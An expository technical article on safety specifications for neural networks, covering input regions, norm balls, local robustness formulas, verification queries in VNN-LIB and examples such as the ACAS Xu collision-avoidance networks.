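# Safety specifications for neural networks: local robustness, output reachability, interval and Lipschitz properties

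## What a safety specification for a neural network says

A safety specification for a neural network is a mathematical statement of which outputs the network may give on which inputs. Engineers write specifications for networks whose mistakes can have serious consequences, such as image classifiers in cars or controllers that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the network satisfies the specification on every input the specification covers, or to find an input for which it doesn't.

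Safety specifications for neural networks ask for less than correctness, because for most networks nobody can specify what correctness is. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures. The classifier is correct if it recognises a dog as a dog and a cat as a cat, but defining mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog is extremely hard, and anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about self-driving cars, where the real standard is what a human would see. A typical specification requires that a tiny change to a picture leave the network's decision unchanged, which a network can satisfy even if it classifies every dog as a cat.

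### A trained network is a fixed function

After training, a neural network's weights are fixed, and the network is a function f that maps an input vector x (such as pixel values or sensor readings) to an output vector f(x). A specification concerns only this function, not the training data or training method.

The function f is computed in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. In verification, this is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU makes f a function of many linear pieces joined at their boundaries. If the layers had no nonlinear function, the whole network would reduce to a single linear map plus a constant, and its properties would be easy to prove.

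A classifier outputs one score for each class and chooses the class with the largest score, written argmax. Scores can tie, so Bollig defines argmax as the set of all top-scoring classes and has the classifier pick the lowest-numbered one. The margin is the winning class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The aircraft networks described below instead choose the class with the *lowest* score, so their specifications must reverse the inequalities.

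One very small network, N, will serve for numerical examples throughout. It has one input x, two hidden units and two outputs:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x)

y1 = h1 + h2 + 0.5, y2 = h1 − h2

We can work out what N computes by treating x ≥ 0 and x < 0 separately. If x ≥ 0, then h1 = x and h2 = 0, so y1 = x + 0.5 and y2 = x. If x < 0, then h1 = 0 and h2 = −x, so y1 = −x + 0.5 and y2 = x. In both cases, y1 = |x| + 0.5 and y2 = x.

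The examples take 0 as the reference input and [−1, 1] as the region around it.

| x | h1 | h2 | y1 | y2 | margin of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The margin y1 − y2 is 0.5 for every x from 0 to 1. For negative x it is 0.5 − 2x, which is larger. So class 1 has the higher score everywhere on the region, by at least 0.5.

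The hidden layer of N uses the same two units as the running example in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). *Reluplex* describes its network's output as always identical to its input, but its equations give |x|. The error doesn't affect the example, which covers only inputs from 0 to 1, where x and |x| are equal, but the claim would be false on [−1, 1].

### The general form

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, put the properties in their survey into one shape:

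for every x in η, f(x) lies in Y.

Here the input region η is the set of inputs that the property covers, and Y is the set of allowed outputs. Whoever writes the specification chooses both. For an image classifier, η is often the set of all images within a small distance of a reference image, under a chosen distance measure, and Y is the set of score vectors in which the correct class has the highest score. For N, with η = [−1, 1] and Y = {(y1, y2) : y1 > y2}, the two-case calculation above is a complete proof that the property holds.

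Where inputs have a physical meaning, the same form can express an operating rule without needing a person to judge pictures. Katz and colleagues worked with a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 small networks replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In one of their specifications, η contains situations in which the intruder is directly ahead, and Y contains the score vectors for which "clear of conflict" is not the chosen advisory.

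Because the specification must hold for every input in η, one bad input falsifies it, however unlikely that input is in practice. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues contrast this with the traditional measure of a classifier, its risk, which is the probability of a misclassification weighted by how often each kind of image occurs. A network can therefore have a very low risk and still violate a specification.

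### Why testing cannot establish it

Suppose someone claims that y1 ≥ 0.5001 for every input to N in [−1, 1]. The claim fails only for inputs less than 0.0001 from 0, which make up one ten-thousandth of the region. A tester who draws 1,000 inputs uniformly at random will miss all of them about nine times in ten, and can then conclude only that failures are probably rare. A single test at x = 0 would have exposed the error, but a network with thousands of input variables has no such obvious place to test.

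Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged that this was not enough to prove that networks accepting a continuous range of inputs were free of faulty behaviour.

The number of possible digital images of a given size is finite, since each colour value has only 256 levels, but it is far too large to test them all. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose images have 150,528 values each. If each value may stay the same or change by one level in either direction, there are 3 to the power 150,528 images to try, a number with more than 71,000 digits.

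### Proof, counterexample, unknown

A verifier commonly searches for a counterexample, an input x in η for which f(x) lies outside Y. The search can end in three ways.

If the verifier shows that no such input exists, the specification holds for every input in η. The proof does not cover inputs outside η, and it no longer applies if retraining changes the network's weights.

If the verifier finds a counterexample, the specification is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that one input. The counterexample does not show whether the network or the specification is at fault. Katz and colleagues encountered both cases. In one of the aircraft networks, they found an input on which the advisory disagreed with the original lookup table. Simulations had also revealed this discrepancy, and the network was to be retrained to remove it. Another property required that "clear of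 conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but the networks' behaviour was judged acceptable.

The remaining answer is "unknown", which includes running out of time. It gives no information about whether the property holds. Ladner and colleagues report a test in which one of the best current verifiers had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers and left 2,994 unresolved. Some of those properties may hold and others may not, so a user can count them all as failures to be cautious but would be guessing to count them as passes.

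Liu and colleagues call a verifier *sound* if it reports that a property holds only when it does. They call it *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only when there is one. A proof from an unsound verifier may be wrong, so designers who want speed usually give up completeness instead. They replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute. For example, a method that bounds the hidden units of N separately finds that h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1. It cannot exclude y1 = 2.5, the value that N would give if both were 1 at once. In fact, h1 and h2 are never both 1, and the true maximum of y1 is 1.5. The method is sound but cannot prove the true statement y1 ≤ 2.

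Complete verification can take a long time, and better engineering alone will not change that. Katz and colleagues proved that the basic question about ReLU networks, whether some input satisfies given linear constraints on inputs and outputs, is NP-complete, meaning that no one knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. The difficulty is that each ReLU is either active or at zero, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations to examine. N has two units and needed two cases, while the aircraft networks have 300 units each. Bollig shows that a computer could in principle always find the answer for ReLU networks and a broad language of specifications, by translating both into a logic of linear inequalities for which a decision procedure exists. An "unknown" result for these networks and specifications therefore reflects the limits of the method and the time available.

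A verification method that is sound on paper may also be unsound when implemented. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they state that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness. In the annual competition, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and an incorrect result loses 150. Some benchmark networks contain planted counterexamples that standard search methods have trouble finding, which expose verifiers that wrongly claim to have proved a property. In the main track in 2026, 8 of the 13 tools had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked the required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result and an early prototype had 955, so it matters which tool produced a proof.

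### Four properties and where they came from

Four kinds of property are in common use. Local robustness requires the network to assign the same class to every input in η. Output reachability concerns the reachable set, the exact set of outputs that the network produces on η. An interval property encloses the reachable set in a convex set, often a box, that may be larger. A Lipschitz property limits the change in output relative to the change in input for any two inputs in η. Because a Lipschitz property compares two inputs, it fits the general form only if one treats two copies of the network as a single function.

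Interest in such properties began with a discovery about image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible change, which they computed by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data, so the effect was not specific to one training run. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed them mainly to the networks' linear behaviour and derived a fast way to produce them. The problem remains after more than a decade of work on attacks and defences, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

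An attack that fails to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists, and verifiers try to provide that proof. Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, for example with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Two verifiers presented at the same conference that year could handle much larger networks. The verifier by Huang and colleagues counted a decision as safe if the class stayed the same throughout a region η. It divided the region into finitely many steps and searched it exhaustively, layer by layer. The other, Reluplex, extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs directly. Katz and colleagues objected that the guarantee from Huang and colleagues' verifier depends on the finite set of points faithfully representing the infinite region. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural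 Networks* (2017) presents a third verifier, which combined a linear approximation of the whole network with a solver for logical formulas but was still prone to timeouts on difficult properties.

These groups and their successors wrote their properties in different notations and for different purposes. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines all four properties side by side for the same f and the same η, and diagrams which can be computed from which. The following sections start from its definitions. The aircraft networks of 2017 have about 13,000 weights and biases each, while the 2026 competition includes an image classifier with 138 million. Each competition problem still consists of a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit, which would have been familiar to researchers in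 2017.

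## Choosing the inputs the property must cover

A proof covers only the input region η, so its usefulness depends largely on the choice of η. A verifier does not help with this choice. It can prove a property over a region full of images that no camera could take, and the result will look just like a useful one.

The usual region contains all inputs within some distance of a reference input, so whoever writes the specification first needs a way to measure the size of a change.

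### Norms, neighbourhoods and clipping

A norm measures the size of a change to many entries as a single number. Suppose one pixel of an image gets brighter by 0.3 and another gets darker by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The L1 norm adds the absolute changes and gives 0.7. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 0.4.

The survey by Huang and colleagues defines the d-neighbourhood of an input x as the set of all x̂ with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ d under the chosen norm. This set is also called a ball, whatever its shape. An L∞ ball is a box in which each entry can vary independently by up to d from its value in x. The network N has a single input, so the three norms agree, and [−1, 1] is the ball of radius 1 around 0 under all of them.

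Some specifications instead limit how many entries may change, a count usually written L0. This count is a valid distance but not a norm, because doubling a change must double its norm, and the changes (0.3, −0.4) and (0.6, −0.8) both have a count of 2. The survey's reason, that L0 violates the triangle inequality, is wrong. If one change affects three pixels and another affects five, the two together affect at most eight.

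A radius means little without a norm, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats both as part of the specification. If a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, each with weight 0.01, an L∞ radius of 0.1 allows every pixel to move by 0.1 at once, which can change the score by up to 0.784. An L2 radius of 0.1 limits the change to 0.028.

The survey's neighbourhood also contains points that are not images. If a pixel has the value 0.02 and d is 0.1, the ball includes points where that pixel's brightness is −0.08. The survey's later definitions require η to lie inside [0, 1]ⁿ, where n is the number of inputs, so the ball must be clipped to the part inside that range. Clipping an L∞ ball is easy because each pixel then ranges from max(0, xᵢ − d) to min(1, xᵢ + d), and the result is still a box.

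A property that holds on the whole ball also holds on the part left after clipping to valid inputs, but a counterexample found on the whole ball may be an input that can never occur. For N, the property y2 ≥ 0 fails on [−1, 1] because y2 = x. If x is a distance, it cannot be negative, so clipping leaves [0, 1], where the property holds.

Many programs also rescale their inputs before passing them to the network. Dividing pixel values by 0.25, for instance, turns a radius of 8/255 into about 0.125 and also changes the clipping limits.

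### Converting a radius from one norm to another

If none of the n entries changes by more than r, the squares of the changes add up to at most nr², so the L2 size of the change is at most r√n. An L∞ ball of radius r therefore fits inside an L2 ball of radius r√n. Similar arguments give the other conversions. Each row of the table starts from a property proved over a ball of radius R and lists the largest balls with the same centre that fit inside it.

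| Norm of the proved ball | L1 radius covered | L2 radius covered | L∞ radius covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | R | R/√n | R/n |
| L2 | R | R | R/√n |
| L∞ | R | R | R |

An image of 28 by 28 pixels has n = 784 and √n = 28, so a proof over an L2 radius of 1.58 covers an L∞ radius of only 1.58/28, or about 0.056. Yet the same L2 ball includes changing any two pixels from black to white, because that change has an L2 size of √2, or about 1.41.

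Converting between norms therefore means proving the property over a larger set than necessary. Someone who needs an L∞ radius of 0.1 but has only an L2 verifier must use an L2 radius of 2.8, and that ball also contains images with seven pixels completely flipped. The proof may well fail on one of those images even though the property holds on the L∞ ball. It is better to choose the norm that fits the disturbance and then find a verifier for it. However, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) remark in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that verification researchers seldom use L2 because it is less efficient to compute with than L∞.

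### Balls, boxes and transformations

Balls around data points are the easiest input sets to specify, because the author needs only a dataset, a norm and a radius. Their weakness is that they cover only inputs near those points. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2023) warn in standard 24029-2, on formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, that a guarantee for one test sample does not extend to the other samples in the dataset.

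The input a deployed system receives may already be perturbed. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) handles this with the inverse ball, the set of all clean inputs from which an attacker could have produced the received one. Distance is symmetric, so for a norm ball the inverse ball has the same shape and radius. But if the attacker can delete words from a text, the inverse ball must contain versions of the received text with words inserted.

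When inputs are physical quantities, the specification writer can give each one a range in its own unit, such as a distance of 500 to 2,000 metres and a closing speed of 0 to 60 metres per second. Together these ranges form a box, which needs no reference input and which an engineer can read and object to. A norm ball works poorly here because its single radius would treat a change of one metre as equal to a change of one metre per second. The aircraft collision-avoidance properties use boxes as input regions. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) also uses intervals, partly because they are easy to interpret. It derives its specifications from several existing algorithms for the same task and keeps only inputs on which those algorithms give useful guidance about what the network should do.

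A box lets each input vary independently, even though real inputs are often related. If two inputs are the speeds of a car's left and right wheels, a box that allows 0 to 40 metres per second for each includes the case where one wheel stands still while the other spins at full speed. Adding a linear constraint, such as a maximum difference between the two speeds, excludes these impossible combinations.

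The third kind of region contains every input that a named transformation can produce from a reference input. The ISO/IEC standard gives the example of an image of a car that must remain "car" under every rotation within 5 degrees. A norm ball cannot replace this set. A 5-degree rotation moves a point 10 pixels from the centre by about 0.87 of a pixel, so some pixel values at the tip of a handwritten 1 change by nearly 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ball containing the rotated image would need an L∞ radius of about 0.9. But at radius 0.5, the balls around all images already contain the same uniform grey picture, and no network can assign that picture to every class at once.

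A rotation has one parameter, the angle, which can make an exact analysis possible. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives such an analysis for models that relate images to text. As the extent of a semantic change grows, the predicted class can change only where the margin between two classes is zero. The method has a formula for each margin, so it solves for these points and sorts them to get the intervals on which the class is constant. It also reports the probability that a uniformly drawn extent keeps the original class.

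Transformation sets are narrow. A photograph that is rotated by 3 degrees and also has sensor noise lies outside the set of pure rotations, unless the specification includes a small ball around each rotated image. The specification must also define the interpolation rule used to compute pixel values after a rotation, because different rules produce different images.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires of a domain

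All these regions should lie within the set of inputs the network was built to handle. ISO/IEC call this set the domain and define it as the possible inputs to the network, characterised by attributes of the environment. Their face recognition example lists a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels, more than 70% of the face visible, and limits on the camera angle.

In these standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The standard requires that clearly defined attributes determine the domain. It recommends that the description be sufficient for the system to do its task as intended, that training data represent the data expected in use, and that the robustness specification set bounds on the attributes. The 2022 draft said only that a domain "needs" clear attributes "to be of practical use".

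The standard defines a bounded domain as one that contains finitely many objects, such as the set of all 8-bit images of a given size. The interval [−1, 1] contains infinitely many numbers, so it is not bounded in this sense, although it is bounded in the usual mathematical sense.

The standard's other terms correspond only roughly to the properties in common use.

| Term in the standard | Meaning there | Nearest term here |
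|---|---|---|
| domain | all possible inputs, described by attributes | the set from which the author selects η |
| stability | how far the output stays the same when inputs change | local robustness, if "output" means the class |
| sensitivity | how far the output varies when inputs change | Lipschitz constant, which also divides by the size of the input change |
| relevance | how one input's effect on the output ranks among all inputs | none of the four properties |
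| reachability | whether an AI agent can reach a set of states in an environment | reachable set, if the states are the network's outputs |

A stability property can take two forms. The first is that the variation stays under a threshold. For scores, this amounts to standard robustness, meaning that no output in the neighbourhood differs from the reference output by more than δ. The second form involves finding the largest stable domain. For a ball, this means finding the certified radius, the distance within which the decision provably stays the same. A draft third part of the ISO/IEC standard, on statistical methods, defines stability more narrowly, requiring "invariant output under specified perturbations".

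According to a note in the published standard's entry for sensitivity, a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its output when an input change is informative. This contradicts the definition above it. The 2022 draft has the sensible version, in which sensitivity means responding to informative changes.

### When the correct label changes inside the ball

In their survey, Huang and colleagues count a nearby input as an adversarial example only if a human would still put it in the original class. Local robustness has no such condition, so it is reasonable to require only if η contains no input that really belongs to another class.

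In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, their algorithm looked for a similar image of a different digit, shifted or rotated it slightly to match the original, and then altered the original towards it as far as the L∞ radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

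| L∞ radius | Label changed, altered by algorithm | Label changed, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested a network proven to give 87% of test images their correct label throughout an L∞ ball of radius 0.4. On the 100 images altered by an algorithm at that radius, the network's output matched the original label 96% of the time but the human labellers' choice only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it matched the labellers' choice 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the ball includes images in which one digit has been turned into another, and the network still gives them the original label.

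A network could do this by first rounding each pixel to 0 or 1. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so the rounding makes the network immune to almost any change smaller than 0.5. But if someone fades the old strokes to 0.6 and draws new ones at 0.4, the rounding restores the old digit. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't expose this fault because the dataset has no such half-faded digits.

Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true class. A radius above ε*(x) includes inputs that the network ought to classify differently. A smaller radius avoids this but leaves out many harmless changes, because norms match human judgement poorly. In one of their examples, a change of L2 size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch plainly visible. They prove that a distance measure free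 of this problem would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, since one could use it to classify any image by finding the nearest labelled image.

Their strongest evidence concerns large radii on simple images, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the same problem at L∞ radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls this radius the most common choice for CIFAR-10. Attacks fooled the team's best network on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 then tried to classify the attacked images, and the team judged that 727 of them no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those 727, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice. The exact count is uncertain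 because the only human labellers were three team members. The attacks also searched only for images that fool one network, so the balls around other test images may contain invalid images too.

One response is to change the requirement. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) distinguishes "constant-in-the-ball" robustness, which compares every output with the label at the centre of the ball, from "exact-in-the-ball" robustness, which compares each output with the true label at that point. People want the exact version, but it requires a mathematical definition of each class, which we don't have for photographs.

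For some tasks, an algorithm can certify whether an edit to the input changes the correct answer. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) uses graph problems of this kind. Training a network to ignore additions to a graph that don't change the answer reduced its errors on them without lowering accuracy, but it also made the network respond less to additions that do change the answer. A different way of running a network with the original weights avoided both problems, so the task itself did not force the trade-off. The paper recommends including answer-changing edits in any test of claimed invariance.

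### When the region is too small

A ball can be too small to be useful. With 256 levels per colour value, an L∞ ball with a radius below 1/255 contains only one digital image, its centre, so proving the property there amounts to running a single test. Larger balls can still exclude ordinary disturbances. For example, brightening a whole picture by a tenth of the scale is an L∞ change of 0.1, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 radius.

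A collection of balls may also miss the data. Nobody knows the exact shape of the set of realistic images, so the usual substitute is the union of balls around the training inputs (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, 2021). Geng and colleagues found that any two MNIST images of the same digit were more than 0.05 apart in L∞ distance, and 0.05 was the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Balls of that radius around the training images covered none of the test images.

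Proofs for a sample of balls can help estimate how often the network is robust, but they guarantee nothing about a new image unless someone also runs the verifier on it. The estimate can also be unreliable. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks that differ only in their random training seed, and found that one with better-than-average certified robustness on one test set may lose its advantage on a second.

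Geng and colleagues propose a different region, consisting of all inputs that switch certain hidden units on and certain others off. In N, the pattern "h1 on, h2 off" selects every x above 0. For the digit 1, they used the units that were on, or off, for at least 99% of the training images, and a verifier proved that no input with this pattern receives another class. The pattern includes 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), which calls balls around data points "extremely overfitted", looks for patterns with as few units as possible to cover more inputs. The drawback is that the region depends on the network being checked. Retraining the network changes the region, and an image of a 1 that the network processes in an unusual way may fall outside it.

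### Setting the radius

Radii often come from habit. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) observes that researchers have chosen them arbitrarily for each dataset, and proposes picking the radius at which attacks reach a target success rate. This is a fair way to compare training methods. For a safety specification it is backwards, because a weaker network would get a smaller region. The radius should come from the disturbance:

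1. Record the same object several times under the conditions of use. The ISO/IEC standard points out that repeated scans of one patient differ because of posture, lighting and noise. Compute the differences on the scale that the network receives.
2. Choose the region to match these differences. Small independent changes to many pixels suggest an L∞ ball, and movement suggests a transformation set. Quantities with units call for a box.
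3. Make the region just large enough to cover the measurements, with some allowance for conditions not recorded. If frames from a fixed camera differ by at most 3 grey levels, an L∞ radius of 4/255 would do.
4. Look for label changes inside the region. For balls, find the smallest distance between two reference inputs with different labels. If it is no more than twice the radius, the balls overlap and the specification contradicts itself. This check sees only images in the dataset, so people should also try to change the label by hand, which worked better than an algorithm on MNIST. If the label changes below the radius from step 3, the region needs a different shape, or that reference input needs a separate rule.
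5. Repeat the verification with a second radius. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) did this for its experiments at 4/255 and 8/255. Accuracy fell slightly for the robust networks at the larger radius, but the conclusions stayed the same.

Some bad choices show up only in the verifier's results. A counterexample with a negative pixel value means that someone forgot to clip the region to valid pixel values. If people looking at a counterexample agree with the network's new class, the network is right and the region is too large at that point. A very high rate of proofs for a network with no special robustness training suggests that the radius is too small. For comparison, at an L∞ radius of 0.1, the ordinarily trained networks of Casadio and colleagues kept the correct class throughout the ball for at most 1.5% of the images tested. A very low rate may mean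 that the network is fragile or that the region is unreasonable, and one has to look at the counterexamples to find out which.

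## Writing a local robustness property

After choosing the input region η, we specify which outputs the network may give there. Local robustness requires the network to assign the same class to every input in η, and researchers have written this requirement as several formulas. A network can satisfy one formula and violate another, and one published formula is true of every network.

### Fix the class, then the inputs

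The property takes three steps to write:

1. Choose the region η.
2. Choose a single class l. For a ball, this is normally the class of the reference input. For a box without a reference input, run the network on any input in the box. Ties aside, no class other than the one it gives can satisfy the property.
3. Require f_l(x) ≥ f_j(x) for every x in η and every class j other than l.

For N, l is class 1. The margin, |x| − x + 0.5, is at least 0.5 for every real x, so the decision is robust around 0 at every radius.

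In logical notation, the three steps give "there exists l such that, for all x in η and all j ≠ l, f_l(x) ≥ f_j(x)". Definition 8 in the survey by Huang and colleagues swaps the first two quantifiers: for all x in η, there exists l such that f_l(x) ≥ f_j(x) for all j. This lets l depend on x. Any list of scores has a largest entry, so the formula holds for any network, even one whose predicted label changes within η.

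A small network whose decision does change shows the difference. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, use one with a single input, hidden units g1 = ReLU(x − 1) and g2 = ReLU(2x + 1), and these scores:

class 0: 2·g1 + g2 + 1, class 1: −g1 + g2 + 2

| x | score of class 0 | score of class 1 | decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | class 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | class 1 |
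| 4/3 | 5.33 | 5.33 | tie |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | class 0 |

For x ≤ 1, class 1 leads by exactly 1, so the network is robust on [−1, 1]. It isn't robust on [−1, 2], because no single class wins at both x = 0 and x = 2. The survey's formula still holds on [−1, 2], because l can be 1 for some inputs and 0 for others.

The mistake is only in the notation. The survey's explanation of the formula has the right order, as do its later formulas for checking robustness from a reachable set, which fix l first. Copying the mistaken formula into a specification language with quantifiers would do harm, because a verifier would then approve any network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) includes a robustness specification written in one such language, Vehicle. The label is an argument of the property there, so whoever writes the specification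 has to supply it before the inputs vary.

### Ties and near-ties

Anderson's network also shows why the choice between ≥ and > matters. On the region [−4/3, 4/3], the two scores are equal at x = 4/3, so class 1 satisfies the property with ≥ but not with >. If the classifier breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered class, as Bollig's does, it outputs class 0 at that point, and the ≥ property holds even though the decision changes within the region.

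The strict version guarantees that the network predicts class l, however ties are broken. Anderson and colleagues use it, and their algorithm reports a tie as a counterexample. A strict formula must exclude j = l, since no score is larger than itself. The survey's formula lets j range over every class, including l, which works only because it uses ≥.

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause trouble in practice because two programs can round the same scores differently. Ladner and colleagues describe how the rules of the 2026 verification competition handle this. A counterexample must lie inside the input region, with no tolerance. If the organisers run the network on the counterexample and the output meets the required condition only to within 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the result does not count against a rival tool that claims a proof. The organisers acknowledge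 that the status of such borderline cases may change depending on how the network is run.

A competition needs a rule for these cases. A safety specification can avoid most of them by requiring f_l(x) ≥ f_j(x) + m, where the margin m is positive and well above any plausible rounding error. N satisfies this on every region for any m up to 0.5.

### Turning the property into a query

Many verifiers expect a description of a counterexample instead of the property itself. This is how the competition's file format, VNN-LIB, works. Cordeiro and colleagues list it among the format's weaknesses that authors must negate "for all" properties by hand. The negation of strict local robustness is that some x in η and some class j ≠ l have f_j(x) ≥ f_l(x). For N on [−1, 1], the core of the query is:

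```
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

The format's indices start at zero, so Y0 is y1 and Y1 is y2. The answer "unsat" means no input satisfies both lines, which proves the property.

Negating a property changes its inequality, so a property with > needs <= in the query, and a property with ≥ needs a strict <. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines version 2.0 of the format, which has both <= and <.

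With three or more classes, the query must join the conditions with "or", since the property is violated if any other class scores at least as high as l. With "and", the verifier searches for an input on which every other class scores at least as high as l. Finding none proves only that l always scores higher than at least one other class, so a ten-class network could misclassify every image in the region and still pass. A reader is unlikely to notice the mistake in the file, because a robustness query for a ten-class image classifier runs to a couple of thousand lines, according to Cordeiro and colleagues. It is safer to generate the query with a program and test that program on a network known to violate the property.

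### The true label or the network's own

For a test image with a known label, l can be either the true label or the class that the network gives the unaltered image. The two are the same if the network classifies the image correctly. If it doesn't, the true-label property fails at the unaltered image, which is the centre of the ball, but the predicted-label property may still hold.

Suppose the correct answer is class 1 for negative x and class 2 for positive x. N outputs class 1 everywhere. If the property uses the predicted label, N is robust around every input at every radius, as is any classifier that ignores its input. If the property uses the true label instead, N fails at every positive input, even at radius 0.

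In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) define robustness by the predicted class and point out that a certificate therefore shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Guaranteeing correctness would require access to the true answer while the system is running, which no current method has.

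*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) uses the true label in its definition instead. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) also does this, and by convention gives a misclassified input a robustness radius of zero. Casadio and colleagues object to using the true label when the property is a training target. Training then penalises a network for misclassifying an image even if its output is stable around that image. This mixes accuracy with robustness, so the engineer can no longer weight the two separately.

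Whether to use the predicted class or the true label depends on when the check takes place. True labels are not available during operation, so a run-time check must use the predicted class. For an evaluation on labelled data, the true label is better, because otherwise a consistently misclassified input would pass. Recording both whether the class is correct and whether it is stable takes little extra effort.

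Testers can use the labels of reference inputs to judge unlabelled inputs. In the survey's test oracle for local robustness, an input passes if it lies within distance d of some correctly labelled input. As written, this condition determines which inputs can be given a known label but does not mention the network's output, so the tester still has to compare the network's class with that label.

### Ruling out one class

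A targeted robustness property rules out a single class j by requiring that, for every x in η, some class l has f_l(x) > f_j(x). This is useful when some mistakes are much worse than others. A car that misreads a stop sign as a "give way" sign will at least slow down, but it may accelerate if it misreads the sign as the end of a speed limit.

This formula has the quantifiers in the same order as the faulty one above, but here the order is correct. The target j stays fixed, and it doesn't matter which class beats it. Suppose that a region contains two inputs, with these scores:

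| input | class A | class B | class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| second | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Ordinary local robustness fails because the decision changes from A to B. The targeted property for C holds because A beats C on the first input and B beats C on the second. If we fixed one l for both inputs, the property would fail, since neither A nor B beats C on both. Applying the same correction to both of the survey's formulas will therefore make the second one wrong.

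The ACAS Xu rule against advising "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead is a targeted property. Flinkow and colleagues explain that the rule allows any of the other four advisories rather than prescribing a particular turn. They see this freedom as typical of specifications for controllers, where engineers want to exclude unsafe actions and let the network select among the rest.

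Ruling out every class except l is ordinary local robustness, and a verifier can prove it by comparing l with one other class at a time. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) does this for its bound-based certificates. An image counts as certified at a given radius only if the proven lower bound on the difference between the true class's score and each other class's score is positive.

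### Limits on how far the outputs may move

The properties so far concern only which class wins. Casadio and colleagues compare this kind with two others that use the size of the outputs. They call the true-label version over a ball *classification robustness*. The second kind is *standard robustness*, which requires

‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ for every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ d,

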